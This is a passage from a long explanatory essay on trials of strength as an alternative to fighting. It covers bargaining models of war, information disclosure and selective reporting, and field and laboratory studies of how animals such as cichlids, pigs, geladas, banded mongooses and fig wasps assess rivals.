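So when A is the weaker side, it reaches its lead of 3 before B reaches its lead of 4 about a quarter of the time. A's average lead at the end is 0.253 × 3 − 0.747 × 4 = −2.23. Each bout changes A's lead by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the trial takes an average of 2.23/0.2, or about 11 bouts. When A is the stronger side, the trial takes about 10 bouts on average, and B reaches its lead first about 15 per cent of the time.

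A settlement saves the pair 40, so the trial leaves them better off on average if a bout costs them less than about 3.6 together, or 9 per cent of the cost of a war. The trial will often reward the side that would have lost a war. When A is lucky in the trial, B willingly gives up about three quarters of a prize that it would have won in a war, because it does not know that it was unlucky.

More accurate bouts would shorten the trial without making it more reliable, because the rivals stop as soon as they can settle. If the stronger side won 75 per cent of bouts, each net win would triple the odds that the winner was the stronger side, and the rivals could settle once A led by one or B led by two. If B were the stronger, the trial would take about two bouts on average, but A would still reach its lead first 31 per cent of the time.

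### Assumptions behind the example

The rivals in this example have the same information but different opinions. Neither treats the other's confidence as evidence, although Harsanyi's argument implies that fully rational rivals would. If A were instead confident because it had seen its own arsenal, B could also learn something from A's willingness to hold the trial or to settle after it.

The rivals also agree about what a bout measures. Suppose instead that B thinks the bouts have nothing to do with war, so its estimate stays at 0.7 whatever the results. A settlement is then possible only if A's estimate falls to 0.7 or below, which happens when B leads by two. Each bout that A wins widens the disagreement, because A becomes more confident and B's estimate does not change. With A three ahead, the estimates would add up to 1.63, compared with 1.5 before the trial. Rivals who want a trial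 to bring them together need to agree on how much its result would prove before either knows which side it will favour.

Finally, the two sides may not both accept a settlement immediately, even if both prefer it to war. When A leads by three, it puts its chance of being the stronger at 0.93, so it expects to win most of the next bouts and further convince B of its strength. If bouts take little effort and carry little risk, A may hold out for better terms than B is willing to offer yet.

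### Who would agree to be tested

Whether a side that knows it is weak will accept a trial depends on how accurate the trial is and whether it is binding. If A knows that it is the stronger side, it expects 100 − 20 = 80 from a war but only 60 from a single binding bout, which it wins 60 per cent of the time. The weaker side expects −20 from a war and 40 from the bout, so it is eager for the bout and A refuses. A will agree to a binding trial only if the trial picks the stronger side at least 80 per cent of the time, which takes a series of about 17 bouts, ignoring any losses from the bouts themselves.

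When the trial is accurate, the weak side is the one with a reason to refuse. An argument that the American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods, suggests that refusing would not help it. Suppose a side can take a test that measures its strength exactly, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, and can then publish the score or keep quiet. If its opponent assumes that a silent side has an average strength of 50, every side that scores above 50 will publish. The silent sides then average 25, so every side above 25 will publish too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and on down the scale, until opponents take silence as a sign of great weakness. Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium even weak sides take the test, because their opponents would think worse of them if they refused.

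Unravelling stops early if a side loses something by taking the test. If the loss is equivalent to 10 points, a side with a score of 20 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 10, the average strength of the sides below it. Every side that scores less than 20 keeps quiet.

It also stops if a side might have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose half of all sides cannot take the test, whatever their strength. Sides that score below about 41 then gain by staying silent too, because 41 is the average strength of all silent sides. The economist Ronald Dye began the study of such cases in 1985 by considering audiences that do not know how much evidence a speaker has.

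A strong side may have reasons to hide its strength. *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023), which models civil war, gives an example in a footnote: rebels could prove that they have money, but if they show where it comes from, the government may cut it off. China's hidden army in Korea was in the same position. When some strong sides stay silent for such reasons, silence is weaker evidence that a side is weak. Conditional disclosure would remove this motive, because a side would reveal its information only if the other were already bound to a stated use of it. Researchers have proposed it for computer programs.

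Fey and Ramsay showed that if the strong do not prove their strength and the costs of war are low enough, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Suppose that each side is strong or weak with equal probability, that a strong side beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, and that equally strong sides have even chances. A strong side then expects to win 70 per cent of wars. A procedure that always ended in peace would have to give strong and weak sides the same share on average, because a side that got less would copy the behaviour of one that got more. Each side's share would therefore have to be at least what a strong side expects from war. With a prize of 100 and a war that costs each side 15, that is 55 each, or 110 in total, which is more than the prize. Such a procedure can exist only if war costs the two sides at least 40 in total.

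Fey and Ramsay consider procedures whose outcome depends on what the sides choose to say and do, so a weak side can imitate a strong one. If an accurate trial revealed whether each side was strong or weak, the rivals could divide the prize 90 to 10 or 50 to 50 according to their strength, even if war would cause only small losses.

### Rehearsing in private and publishing the good results

A side that holds bouts in private and reports only some of them can make itself look stronger than it is. Suppose a strong side wins 60 per cent of its bouts and a weak one 40 per cent, and a rival publishes a record of three wins. If the rival fought only those three bouts, a strong side would produce this record 21.6 per cent of the time and a weak one 6.4 per cent, so the odds that the rival is strong rise by a factor of 1.5³ = 3.4. If the rival fought ten bouts and published three of its wins, the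 odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, because a strong side wins at least three bouts out of ten 99 per cent of the time and a weak one 83 per cent.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, work out when this possibility undermines a tester's credibility. In their model, a sender announces a test in advance and publishes its result. It may then run more tests in secret and publish whichever results it chooses, but it cannot falsify any. Only the sender knows how many more tests it can run. Their example is the drug industry, where companies register trials in advance but have sometimes hidden or delayed the results of studies they ran after a drug's approval, as Merck did with its painkiller Vioxx.

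The number of possible tests matters less than whether the audience knows it. If everyone knows that the sender can run at most five more tests, it can run five that reveal nothing and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If the audience is sufficiently unsure of the number, the sender may do worse in every equilibrium than one that could promise not to run more tests. If the audience is almost certain of the number, there is an equilibrium in which the sender loses very little.

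The damage also depends on how likely the audience thinks good news is after the announced test. In one of their examples, the audience does nothing for the sender if it thinks good news is less than one third likely, responds favourably between one third and two thirds, and responds most favourably above two thirds. A sender whose first test brings the audience's estimate to three quarters has nothing to gain from further tests. If the estimate is only one half, the sender can run a conclusive test in secret and publish it only if the news is good. The audience knows this, so it takes silence as a bad sign.

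In a trial of strength, an indecisive public result is therefore the most suspect, because the side that produced it had the most to gain from further secret bouts. The rivals can guard against this by agreeing on the number of bouts beforehand and holding them in front of both sides. A side can still rehearse and withdraw before the trial if it finds that it would lose.

### Why the loser of a binding trial may fight anyway

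Suppose A and B agree that the whole prize goes to whichever side first gains the lead needed for a settlement, three bouts for A or four for B, and A gets its lead first. B still puts its own chance of being the stronger at 0.41, so it would do better to fight a war, which is worth 41 − 20 = 21 to it, than to keep its word, which is worth nothing.

B would keep its word if it stood to lose more than 21 by breaking it. A third party could hold a deposit of that size, or B could expect to lose at least as much in later dealings with others who had heard about it. Without such a penalty, the trial has to continue until the loser's estimate of its chance of winning the fight falls below 0.2. The trial is then much longer, but its result is wrong less often.

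| | To divide the prize | To make the loser give up all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead that A needs | 3 bouts | 6 bouts |
| Lead that B needs | 4 bouts | 7 bouts |
| Average length if B is stronger | 11 bouts | 30 bouts |
| Chance that A gets its lead first if B is stronger | 25% | 8% |

The winner may also break an agreement. Suppose that A and B had promised to split the prize 60 to 40 in favour of whichever side won the bouts. Once A leads by three, a war is worth 73 to it, so it would rather fight than accept 60. Fey and Ramsay state the general condition that, if either side can use force at any time, a settlement must give each side at least what it expects from a war, given everything it has learned by then. After A's lead of three, only divisions that give A between 73 and 79 meet this condition, and the rivals could have negotiated one of these without a prior agreement. A promise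 that nobody enforces can only help them choose a division within that range.

### How slowly fighting reveals strength

If rivals do not hold a trial, they learn their relative strength from the war itself. *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, a draft by Fearon and Jin (2021), studies how long this takes by modelling a government that makes repeated offers to a rebel group while the two fight. The rebels know whether they are strong or weak, while the government initially puts the probability that they are weak at 75 per cent.

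When strong and weak rebels differ only in how much fighting harms them, the war is short. With one offer a month it lasts less than two months on average, and with one offer a day it lasts three days at most. A weak group refuses the first low offers because it knows the government will soon offer more. The government cannot credibly promise to wait before raising its offer, so its offers rise quickly to what a strong group would accept.

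Even slight uncertainty about military strength prolongs the war. In the baseline case, the rebels win half of the wars that end in a military victory. If the government doesn't know whether it faces a strong group that wins 51 per cent of these wars or a weak group that wins 49 per cent, the average war lasts 4.4 months instead of two, and the longest possible war lasts nine months instead of three. The government has a reason to hold back. It would willingly give a strong group enough to stop fighting, but it would regret giving a weak group as much, because it is more likely to beat a weak group.

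In another case, a weak group would survive for a year on average, while a strong one cannot be defeated. With monthly offers, the average war lasts about 1.2 years and the longest almost three, even though both sides are bound by any deal they make.

The war is longer still if the government can return to fighting after a deal. A weak group that accepted a modest offer would reveal its weakness, and the government would then push it down to the least it could get by fighting. So the weak group refuses every such offer. The government makes only offers that everyone knows will fail, and waits for the rebels to be defeated or to prove their strength by surviving. If o is the government's initial odds that the rebels are weak, o* the odds at which it would rather pay a strong group's price, and λ the yearly rate at which each kind of group is defeated, then the fighting goes on for at least

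T = ln(o/o*)/(λ_weak − λ_strong)

unless one side is defeated first. In the case above, the odds start at 3 and have to fall to about 0.02, and the rates differ by 1 a year, so a strong group has to fight for about five years before the government offers it acceptable terms.

The reasoning is the same as in the example of the bouts, with survival in place of victories. Five years of survival divide the odds by almost 150. A lead of 13 bouts would do the same, and a side that won 60 per cent of its bouts would build up that lead in about 65 bouts. If the bouts measured the quality that decides the war, they could replace years of fighting. But a weak group could refuse the bouts, whereas it cannot avoid being tested in a war.

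Fearon argued in an earlier paper that such wars would end quickly if deals were binding and offers frequent. He drops that claim in his draft with Jin. Baliga and Sjöström also reject it. They show that when the least a strong group will accept and the least the government will accept add up to more than the prize, the strong group must be prepared to fight for some time in every equilibrium, however frequent the offers are. Otherwise a weak group would "feign strength" by refusing every offer a strong group would refuse. To prevent this, the government has to delay a good offer long enough for the delay to hurt a weak group more than a strong one.

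Fearon and Jin use their model to argue that the most useful outside help depends on why rivals fight. If both are too optimistic, an outsider can help by giving them better military analysis. If they fight because a concession would reveal weakness and invite further demands, an outsider does more good by guaranteeing the settlement. A trial of strength can give rivals better information about who would win, but it does not guarantee the settlement.

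### Better information about the stakes

In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) examine whether better information about the prize makes peace between rivals more likely. In their model, each side privately estimates how much it would gain by prevailing and chooses how far to escalate before it concedes. The longer both hold out, the greater the risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A side that concedes before the disaster gets 1, and its opponent gets 1 plus the prize's value to that opponent.

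If both sides learn more about their own stakes, and neither becomes more optimistic on average, peace becomes more likely. For example, if the prize is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 to each side, independently, the chance of avoiding disaster is 28.6 per cent when neither side knows its own value and 53.3 per cent when both do. Better knowledge spreads out their estimates, so a side is more likely to find that the prize is worth little to it and concede early. An early concession by either side is enough to end the confrontation.

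Better information for only one side can reduce the chance of peace if the two start out unequally informed. If they start out equally well informed, a small improvement for one raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement for both. In the paper's example of unequal information, one side knows exactly what the prize is worth to it and the other knows little more than its average value. The poorly informed side gives way almost immediately to most opponents, and disaster is very unlikely. As it learns more, it stands firm more often, and the chance of peace falls.

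In Sorokin and Winter's model, each side learns about its own stakes, not about who would win. Their proofs require that what one side learns has no bearing on the other's payoff, and they make no claim about other cases. Information about relative strength does not meet this condition, because any increase in A's chance of winning lowers B's. Their results therefore do not directly support trials of strength. They could apply to a military exercise from which a government learned how little it would gain from conquering a province, but the one-sided result is a reason not to assume that such lessons always make peace more likely.

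### Arming for the test

Rivals who expect a trial can prepare for it, and the preparation may undo the trial's benefits. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019), by Adam Meirowitz, Massimo Morelli, Kristopher Ramsay and Francesco Squintani, treats war as a punishment for getting into a dispute. An institution that makes war less likely makes the punishment milder, which gives each side more reason to arm. In the paper's model, direct peace talks reduce the chance of war for any given level of arms, but they also lead the rivals to arm more, and the net effect is more war.

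A simple game shows how this can happen. Each side can arm at a cost of 10 before a dispute over a prize of 100. Two unarmed sides split the prize equally, and an armed side takes 90 from an unarmed one. Two armed sides fight at a cost of 45 each, so each expects 50 − 45 = 5 from the war.

| | Opponent arms | Opponent does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −5 | 80 |
| Do not arm | 10 | 50 |

If both sides follow the same strategy, each arms with probability 2/3. Both arm and go to war in 44 per cent of disputes, and each side gains 23 on average. Suppose a free trial leads two armed sides to divide the prize equally half of the time, and that otherwise they fight. Arming against an armed opponent is now worth (50 + 5)/2 − 10 = 17.5, more than the 10 an unarmed side gets, so both sides always arm. Although the trial prevents half of the wars between armed rivals, the increase in arming raises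 the frequency of war to 50 per cent of disputes and reduces each side's gain to 17.5.

Meirowitz and his co-authors found that some institutions avoid this fault. A mediator who receives confidential reports from both sides and recommends a settlement can, by following the right rules, reduce the chance of war and keep arming to a minimum. So besides accuracy, the details of a trial matter, in particular how much a side gains by having armed.

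Rivals may also train for the contest instead of for war. If the weaker side learns to win half of the bouts, their results no longer help predict who would win a war. An opponent that still relies on the old figure of 60 per cent will keep changing its estimates because of chance results. Trials are therefore most informative when practising for them would also make a side better at war.

### Whether cheaper contests become more frequent

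When a challenger can win the prize through a contest, lowering the contest's cost makes it worth entering with a smaller chance of success. A challenger with a chance p of winning a prize of 100 gains on average if 100p exceeds the cost of the contest. If a war costs it 20, it needs a chance above 20 per cent. If it could force its opponent into a binding trial that cost 2, it would need only a chance above 2 per cent, so it would have reason to raise claims that it now leaves alone. The opponent's ability to refuse a challenge protects against this, and a custom that shames anyone who refuses removes that protection.

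Fey and Ramsay find a similar pattern for war itself. In any bargaining procedure, a side whose cost of fighting is hidden from its opponent runs at least as high a risk of war when that cost is low as when it is high. This result compares different possible costs for one side in the same situation, so it does not show what would happen if war became less costly for everyone. Their threshold for uncertain strength is relevant to that question. In the example with strong and weak sides, a peaceful procedure is possible when war costs the two sides 40 together, but not when it costs them 30.

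Sorokin and Winter conclude, by contrast, that making each step of escalation safer changes neither the total risk of disaster nor the chance of peace, because both sides go further before they concede. By this logic, rivals who added a few safe rounds of sparring to the start of a crisis would reach the dangerous rounds as often as before, unless the sparring changed what they believed or wanted.

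Trials of strength can do less harm in total than wars even if they are more frequent. If a trial does a tenth as much harm as a war and always settles the dispute, rivals could hold up to ten times as many trials as they would have fought wars without doing more harm overall. If one trial in five leads to a war anyway, each trial does on average 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 times the harm of a war, so total harm increases once disputes become more than about 3.3 times as frequent.

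## Animal contests in the laboratory and the wild

Animals cannot lodge deposits or call in mediators, so their contests show what a trial of strength can achieve through information alone. Biologists stage contests between animals of known size in tanks and pens. In the wild, they watch contests or provoke responses with recorded calls. They can usually tell whether the bigger animal wins, but finding out why the loser leaves is much harder, because an animal that retreats early may have judged its opponent stronger or may simply have run out of energy.

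### Staged fights between cichlid fish

Males of *Nannacara anomala*, a small cichlid fish, fight in a regular order. They display side-on, then beat their tails, driving water against each other, and finally seize each other by the mouth and wrestle. In *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, Enquist and Jakobsson (1986) paired males that differed clearly in weight. The weight difference predicted the winner very well. The smaller the difference, the longer the fish fought and the more often they escalated from tail-beating to mouth-wrestling.

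Enquist, Leimar and three colleagues published a fuller test in 1990, using fights between males of the same species. They compared the fights with the version of the sequential assessment model that allows for several kinds of behaviour. As the model predicted, the fights went through distinct phases, and the more demanding and revealing behaviours came later, in the longer fights between fish of similar ability.

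Leimar and McNamara describe this use of the model as tentative and the agreement as qualitative. The phases came in the right order and the size difference had the right kind of effect, which is a weaker result than forecasting how long a given pair would fight. The model also assumes that every phase measures the same quantity, the rivals' relative strength. *Assessment of Swimming Performance, Body Size and Aggression in a Dwarf Cichlid*, a student project on the same species, set out to show that each phase tests a different quality, such as body size or swimming performance. If so, a fish that does worse in one phase may still have reason to go on to the next, because it might be better at wrestling than at beating its tail.

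### Why short fights do not prove that losers judge their opponents

Mutual assessment predicts the link between a small size difference and a long fight, but fish that never judged each other could also produce it. Suppose ten animals have strengths from 1 to 10, and each gives up after as many minutes as its strength, whoever it meets. The weaker animal's strength then sets the length of the fight. Nine pairs differ by 1, and their weaker animals have strengths from 1 to 9, so their fights last 5 minutes on average. Five pairs differ by 5, and their fights last 3 minutes on average. Only one pair differs by 9, and its fight lasts 1 minute. The average fight therefore gets shorter as the gap widens.

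*The mismeasure of animal contests* (Taylor and Elwood, 2003) exposed this weakness in the earlier evidence. Its separate test of winners and losers can be illustrated by comparing the ten animals above with ten others that do judge their opponents and fight for 10 minutes minus the difference in strength.

| | Each animal fights to its own limit | The weaker animal leaves once it detects the gap |
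|---|---|---|
| Average fight when strengths differ by 1 | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Average fight when strengths differ by 9 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Effect of one more point of loser's strength | 1 minute longer | half a minute longer |
| Effect of one more point of winner's strength | half a minute longer | half a minute shorter |

Whether animals judge their opponents or each fights to its own limit, fights are shorter when one animal is much stronger, and stronger losers last longer. If the loser judges its opponent, it gives up sooner against a stronger winner. If each animal fights to its own limit, fights with stronger winners tend to last slightly longer, because strong winners can beat fairly strong losers, which hold out longer.

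Gammell and Hardy (2003), in *Contest duration*, called the paper important and accepted that the existing evidence could be misleading. They wrote that many animals might settle contests by knowing only their own strength, not their opponent's. Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, went further, reporting that most earlier studies supporting mutual assessment had used analyses that could not distinguish it from self-assessment.

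The test still doesn't distinguish mutual assessment from cumulative assessment, but researchers can do so by pairing animals of equal strength. Under cumulative assessment, damage decides when an animal leaves, so two strong rivals should hold out longer than two weak ones. Under mutual assessment, the animals only compare themselves with each other, so two strong rivals should take no longer than two weak ones, because the difference in strength is zero in both cases.

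### Results across species

A 2019 meta-analysis across species by Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, *All by Myself?*, found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment, but the self-assessment models don't describe these fights well either. In *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that in 34 of 36 species whose behaviour supported self-assessment, the fights broke the models' assumptions. The original models assume that rivals display in a single phase and never touch, but many of these animals hit each other or moved from one phase to another.

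Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, asked whether the danger of fighting explains why some species judge their opponents and others don't. An animal that always fights to its limit suffers heavily each time it loses, and it will lose many times in its life. They therefore expected species that fight with weapons to use mutual assessment, and species that only display or wrestle to rely on self-assessment. Building on the 2019 database, they collected 80 correlations between fight length and the animals' strength, half for winners and half for losers, from 36 species.

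| | Species that use weapons on each other | Species that fight without weapons or only display |
|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 22 | 14 |
| Stronger losers | Fight longer | No consistent effect |
| Stronger winners | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
| Species whose fights escalate | 91% | 71% |

The armed species fitted self-assessment, the opposite of what Massote and her co-authors had expected. Of the others, five appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment and four fitted neither. The researchers prefer the explanation that costly weapons evolve where losing a contest means losing most of one's chances to breed, so an animal has little to gain by leaving early, however strong its opponent. On this view, heavy losses in fights result from high stakes and do not push animals towards assessing each other. The idea fits models of fatal fighting,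 in which the value of an animal's future decides whether it retreats, but the meta-analysis did not measure how much losers in each species lose.

Other explanations are possible. Animals with big weapons may be better at withstanding blows. In fiddler crabs, for example, males with a more forceful claw also have a stronger shell where opponents usually grip it. Some animals may not be able to judge an opponent while grappling with it.

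The pooled figures also combine very different results. Sampling error does not explain about 87 per cent of the variation between them. Most of this unexplained variation came from differences between individual samples, and almost none from differences between species or from shared ancestry. Assigning each species a single strategy may therefore be a mistake. Some mantis shrimps strike each other hard enough to cause injury, yet researchers have found mutual assessment in their fights.

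Animals can also change strategy during a fight, which is another reason for caution. Massote and colleagues cite studies in which animals used mutual assessment before they touched and self-assessment once they were fighting with weapons. Camerlink's group describes the same switch in killifish. When the dangerous phase takes up most of the total time, the length of the whole fight may not reveal that the animals compared themselves at the start. An animal that assessed its rival and left at once may be missing from the data because an observer would not have recorded a fight. The meta-analysis is therefore fairly good evidence that animals with weapons, once engaged, often fight until they reach their own limit, but it is much weaker evidence about the displays that come first, which are the part of the contest that most resembles a trial of strength.

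### Pigs that meet for the first time

Experiments with domestic pigs separate the opening of a contest from the fight. Camerlink and her co-workers raised 316 pigs with their own litters, so the pigs had almost no experience of strangers. At ten weeks of age, each pig met an unfamiliar one in a pen with nothing in it to compete for. Some pairs were within 5 per cent of each other in weight, and others differed by more than 20 per cent. The contest ended when one pig retreated and did not retaliate for a minute. Two weeks later, just over half the pigs joined new groups, where they fought repeatedly with strangers, while the rest stayed with their litters. At 13 weeks, all the pigs had a second contest with an unfamiliar opponent.

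Many pairs of pigs produced a clear winner without fighting, most often pairs of unequal weight in the second contest. Whether pigs judge each other depends on their experience. In the first contest, time and injuries increased with the loser's weight and did not depend on the winner's, which suggests self-assessment. In the second contest, pigs with only that earlier experience expended less before fighting began when the winner was heavier, as mutual assessment predicts, but this effect disappeared once they were biting. Pigs with intense experience of group fighting showed self-assessment, like pigs in their first contest.

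Camerlink's team conclude that a little mild experience helps a pig learn to judge its opponents, but that a lot of fighting may lead it to rely on its own limit. Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020) partly support this in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*. They counted how often piglets play-fought before weaning and staged contests between them at eight weeks. The pigs that had played most showed self-assessment, although the researchers had expected them to be the best at judging opponents. Those that had played little fitted neither strategy. The researchers suggest that play teaches a pig how strong it is itself. The finding rests on 19 pairs that had played a lot and 19 that had played little.

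Staged contests let researchers choose the animals' sizes and control their experience, which is the only reliable way to find out whether experience changes how animals judge each other. But staging a contest also changes the stakes. The pigs had no food, mate or territory to win, although Weller and colleagues point out that pigs fight strangers anyway to establish the rank that later decides who eats first. To protect the pigs, the researchers also stopped any contest that became too severe. Such experiments therefore cannot show who would have won a fight without limits, and researchers have to use the animals' size as a proxy for that result.

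### A swordtail with two rivals

Real disputes often involve more than two animals. Among male green swordtails, small fish that compete for females, the larger male usually wins. Green, Kelley and Caves (2025), in *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment*, tested how a male divides his attention between two rivals. They put each of 26 males in a tank with a live female in a clear cylinder in the middle and a tablet at each end showing an animated male. The two animated males differed only in size. Each fish faced seven such pairs, and the researchers measured how long he stayed near the larger rival.

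They then compared seven statistical models of this behaviour. The time a male spent near the larger rival should have depended on his own size if he used self-assessment, and on the difference between his size and the rival's if he used mutual assessment. Both models did worse than one that left out size. The best predictor was the average size of the two rivals. When the rivals were larger on average, the male stayed away from the bigger one and seemed to spend more time near the female, though this last estimate was uncertain.

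The best model received 57 per cent of the statistical weight, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. An animated fish cannot strike or retreat, and time spent near a screen is only a rough substitute for willingness to fight, so the experiment provides little evidence about when a male gives up. An earlier study of real contests between two male swordtails supported mutual assessment, but this experiment gives some reason to doubt that findings from contests between two rivals also hold when there are three.

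### Red deer stags and territorial butterflies

In the autumn rut, a red deer stag gathers a group of hinds and defends them against challengers. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon described in 1979 how challenges escalate from roaring to parallel walking to antler fights unless one stag withdraws. Many challenges end before the antlers touch, but fights can leave a stag with lasting injuries.

Unlike animals in staged fights, these stags compete for a real prize, the hinds. They choose whether to challenge, and nobody steps in when a fight turns dangerous. But an observer can rarely separate a stag's strength from how much he wants to win. A stag that roars more than his rival may be stronger, or he may have more hinds to lose. A challenger that leaves may have judged his opponent to be stronger, or he may be tired from roaring.

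Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they look out for females, and contest the patches in flight. In a field experiment from the 1970s, a biologist caught a male that held a patch and released him after another male had moved in. The new occupant always won the brief contest that followed, as if the butterflies followed a rule that the resident keeps the patch. But Leimar and McNamara report that in later field observations, a male that left his patch for a while usually won it back. An experiment in a large cage then showed that a male persisted longer if he had recently met females near the patch. What he expected to gain therefore affected the result, and an observer who knew only the males' sizes would have missed this.

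### Recorded calls and wild monkeys

Playing recorded calls lets researchers control what a wild animal learns about a rival. Geladas, monkeys that live in the highlands of Ethiopia, are well suited to this method. Their gatherings can exceed a thousand, so males often meet strangers. A leader male lives with up to a dozen females, and bachelor males try to defeat him and take them over. Leaders approach groups of bachelors, provoke a chase and finish with a series of loud calls. High-status males in their prime give more calls in each series, and in deeper voices. Leaders that display more often are less likely to face a challenge.

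Benítez, Pappano and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate*, chose the best and worst calls from recordings of 50 males. They hid a loudspeaker about 29 metres from each of 60 geladas (20 leaders, 20 bachelors and 20 females) and played each animal a strong caller and a weak one, five minutes apart. Bachelors approached the weak callers much more than the strong ones. The males that approached went on average as far as the loudspeaker or past it, and they threatened the hidden caller in 73 per cent of cases. Leaders rarely moved, but they looked longer towards strong callers. Females responded similarly to both kinds of call.

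In a real fight, an animal may give up because it has reached its own limit, not because it has judged its rival to be stronger. Playback experiments avoid this problem. Listening takes almost no effort and causes no injury, so a bachelor gelada that stayed away from a strong caller was acting on what he had learned about his rival. In both geladas and pigs, the clearest signs that animals use information about an opponent therefore come from before they touch.

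It is less certain that the geladas compared the caller with themselves. Bachelors and leaders differ in motive as well as strength, since a bachelor can gain females by beating a leader, while leaders are no threat to each other. A bachelor that avoided every strong caller, without considering his own strength, would have behaved the same way. The researchers had recordings of 11 of the leaders, so they could compare each male's own calls with his response. Leaders with better calls reacted more strongly to strong callers, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation for weak callers was 0.49, which could be due to chance, but 11 males are too few to show that the two correlations differ.

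Better evidence comes from 291 natural displays, in which males were more likely to join in when their calls were similar in quality to those of the other males calling. We would expect this if males compared themselves with the callers, because it is hardest to tell who would win when rivals are evenly matched.

Earlier experiments on chacma baboons found that males were more likely to answer the calls of males close to them in rank. But most of the callers were familiar, so a baboon could have relied on its memory of the caller instead of judging the call. In the one experiment with unknown callers, males of every rank paid more attention to the stronger calls. Benítez and colleagues also played geladas some calls from males the listeners may have known, though familiarity made little difference in the natural displays. No playback experiment can show that the calls predict who would win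 a fight, since no fight follows.

### Fights between groups of banded mongooses

Most research on contests concerns two individuals, but groups also fight each other. Scientists have often assumed that groups judge each other's strength, and have played the calls of strangers to hyenas and chimpanzees to learn how they gather information. Banded mongooses gave researchers a chance to study real fights. These small African carnivores live in groups of about 10 to 30 adults and fight their neighbours over food and females. Among deaths with a known cause, these fights account for at least 10 per cent of adult deaths and 20 per cent of infant deaths.

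Over 21 years, observers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park recorded 633 contests between groups. They saw no physical contact in 280 and physical fighting in 230, and could not classify the other 123 from their notes. Of the classified contests, 55 per cent went no further than cries, battle lines, chases or flight. Sixty of the 633 led to severe injury or death.

Rayner and her colleagues applied Taylor and Elwood's test to 253 of these contests. They used the number of adult males as one measure of a group's strength, because earlier work had shown that it predicts which group wins, and defined the group that retreated as the loser. Nobody had recorded how long the contests lasted, so they used whether a contest turned physical instead. The odds of a physical fight rose by about 70 per cent with each standard deviation increase in the number of males in the losing group. If the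 groups had judged each other, a fight should have been less likely when the winning group was larger. Instead, the estimated odds rose by about 27 per cent, though the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 88 per cent.

The researchers conclude that groups with many males tend to escalate regardless of their opponents' strength. They reason that a group has a long time to learn its own numbers, through play and quarrels among its members, but only moments to count a rival group. They also tested whether a few bold individuals might draw the others into a fight without any collective judgement, and still found self-assessment the better explanation. Groups whose oldest male is older are also more likely to win, but his age had no clear effect on whether fights turned physical.

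The notes did not record which group attacked first, so the study counted a fight that one side forced on the other as a decision by both. The records would also omit any group that heard its neighbours and turned away before they met. Despite these gaps, the study suggests that animals do not always use the information a trial of strength offers, even when lives are at stake. A display before a fight reduces losses only if the weaker side can read it in time and then acts on what it learns.

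### Species without ritual

Some animals go straight to dangerous fighting, as honeybee queens do even though their opponents are probably relatives. Their weapons differ from those of deer. Leimar and McNamara cite research suggesting that in many animals weapons began as small, dangerous spikes or tusks, and grew larger and more elaborate as rivals began to use them to judge each other's status. Honeybee stings and the jaws of male fig wasps did not change in this way, and remain efficient at injuring and killing.

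Animals can learn about their opponents even in a fight to the death. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are valuable because they are hard to find. Biologists took a version of the sequential assessment model that includes dangerous fighting and fitted it to data on these contests. The model predicted whether a fight ended in a fatal injury or with one male giving up. The males assessed each other by fighting, so no safer trial could have replaced the fight.

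Fig wasps show how much related species can differ. In *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008) cut open figs from trees around Brisbane and watched the males under a microscope. The males of both species are wingless. They hatch inside a closed fig, mate there with the females that emerge and fight each other with their jaws.

In one species, *Sycoscapter* sp. A, 18 observed fights lasted 27 seconds on average. The male with the longer jaws won 14 of them, so a male that measured his rival could have predicted most results. But there was no sign that weaker males withdrew beforehand. If they had, the remaining fights would have been between well-matched males, but the fighters were no better matched than males paired at random. Stronger losers held out for longer, and the winner's size had no effect on how long the fight lasted, which again fits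 self-assessment. Thirteen of the 18 losers suffered injuries, eight of them life-threatening, while no winner was hurt.

Moore and colleagues tested whether animals skip assessment when a single prize matters most by comparing the six species of fig wasp whose fighting strategies researchers had described.

| Species | Females per fig | Males per fig | What males do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycoscapter* sp. A | 3.9 | 1.6 | Fight without assessing |
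| *Philotrypesis* sp. A | 4.1 | 2.9 | Assess, and retreat if likely to lose |
| *Philotrypesis* sp. B | 7.0 | 3.2 | Assess, and attack weaker males |
| *Idarnes* sp. 1 | 16.3 | 5.2 | Assess, and retreat if likely to lose |
| *Idarnes* sp. 2 | 14.3 | 6.9 | Assess, and retreat if likely to lose |
| *Idarnes* sp. 3 | 14.0 | 14.5 | Assess, and retreat if likely to lose |

The species that fights without assessing has the fewest females in each fig, and so the fewest other chances to mate, as the theory predicts. However, *Philotrypesis* sp. A has almost as few and its males retreat, so the evidence from these six species is weak. Leimar and McNamara describe a wider comparison that also supports the theory, in which males suffer worse injuries in species where fewer females emerge in a fig.

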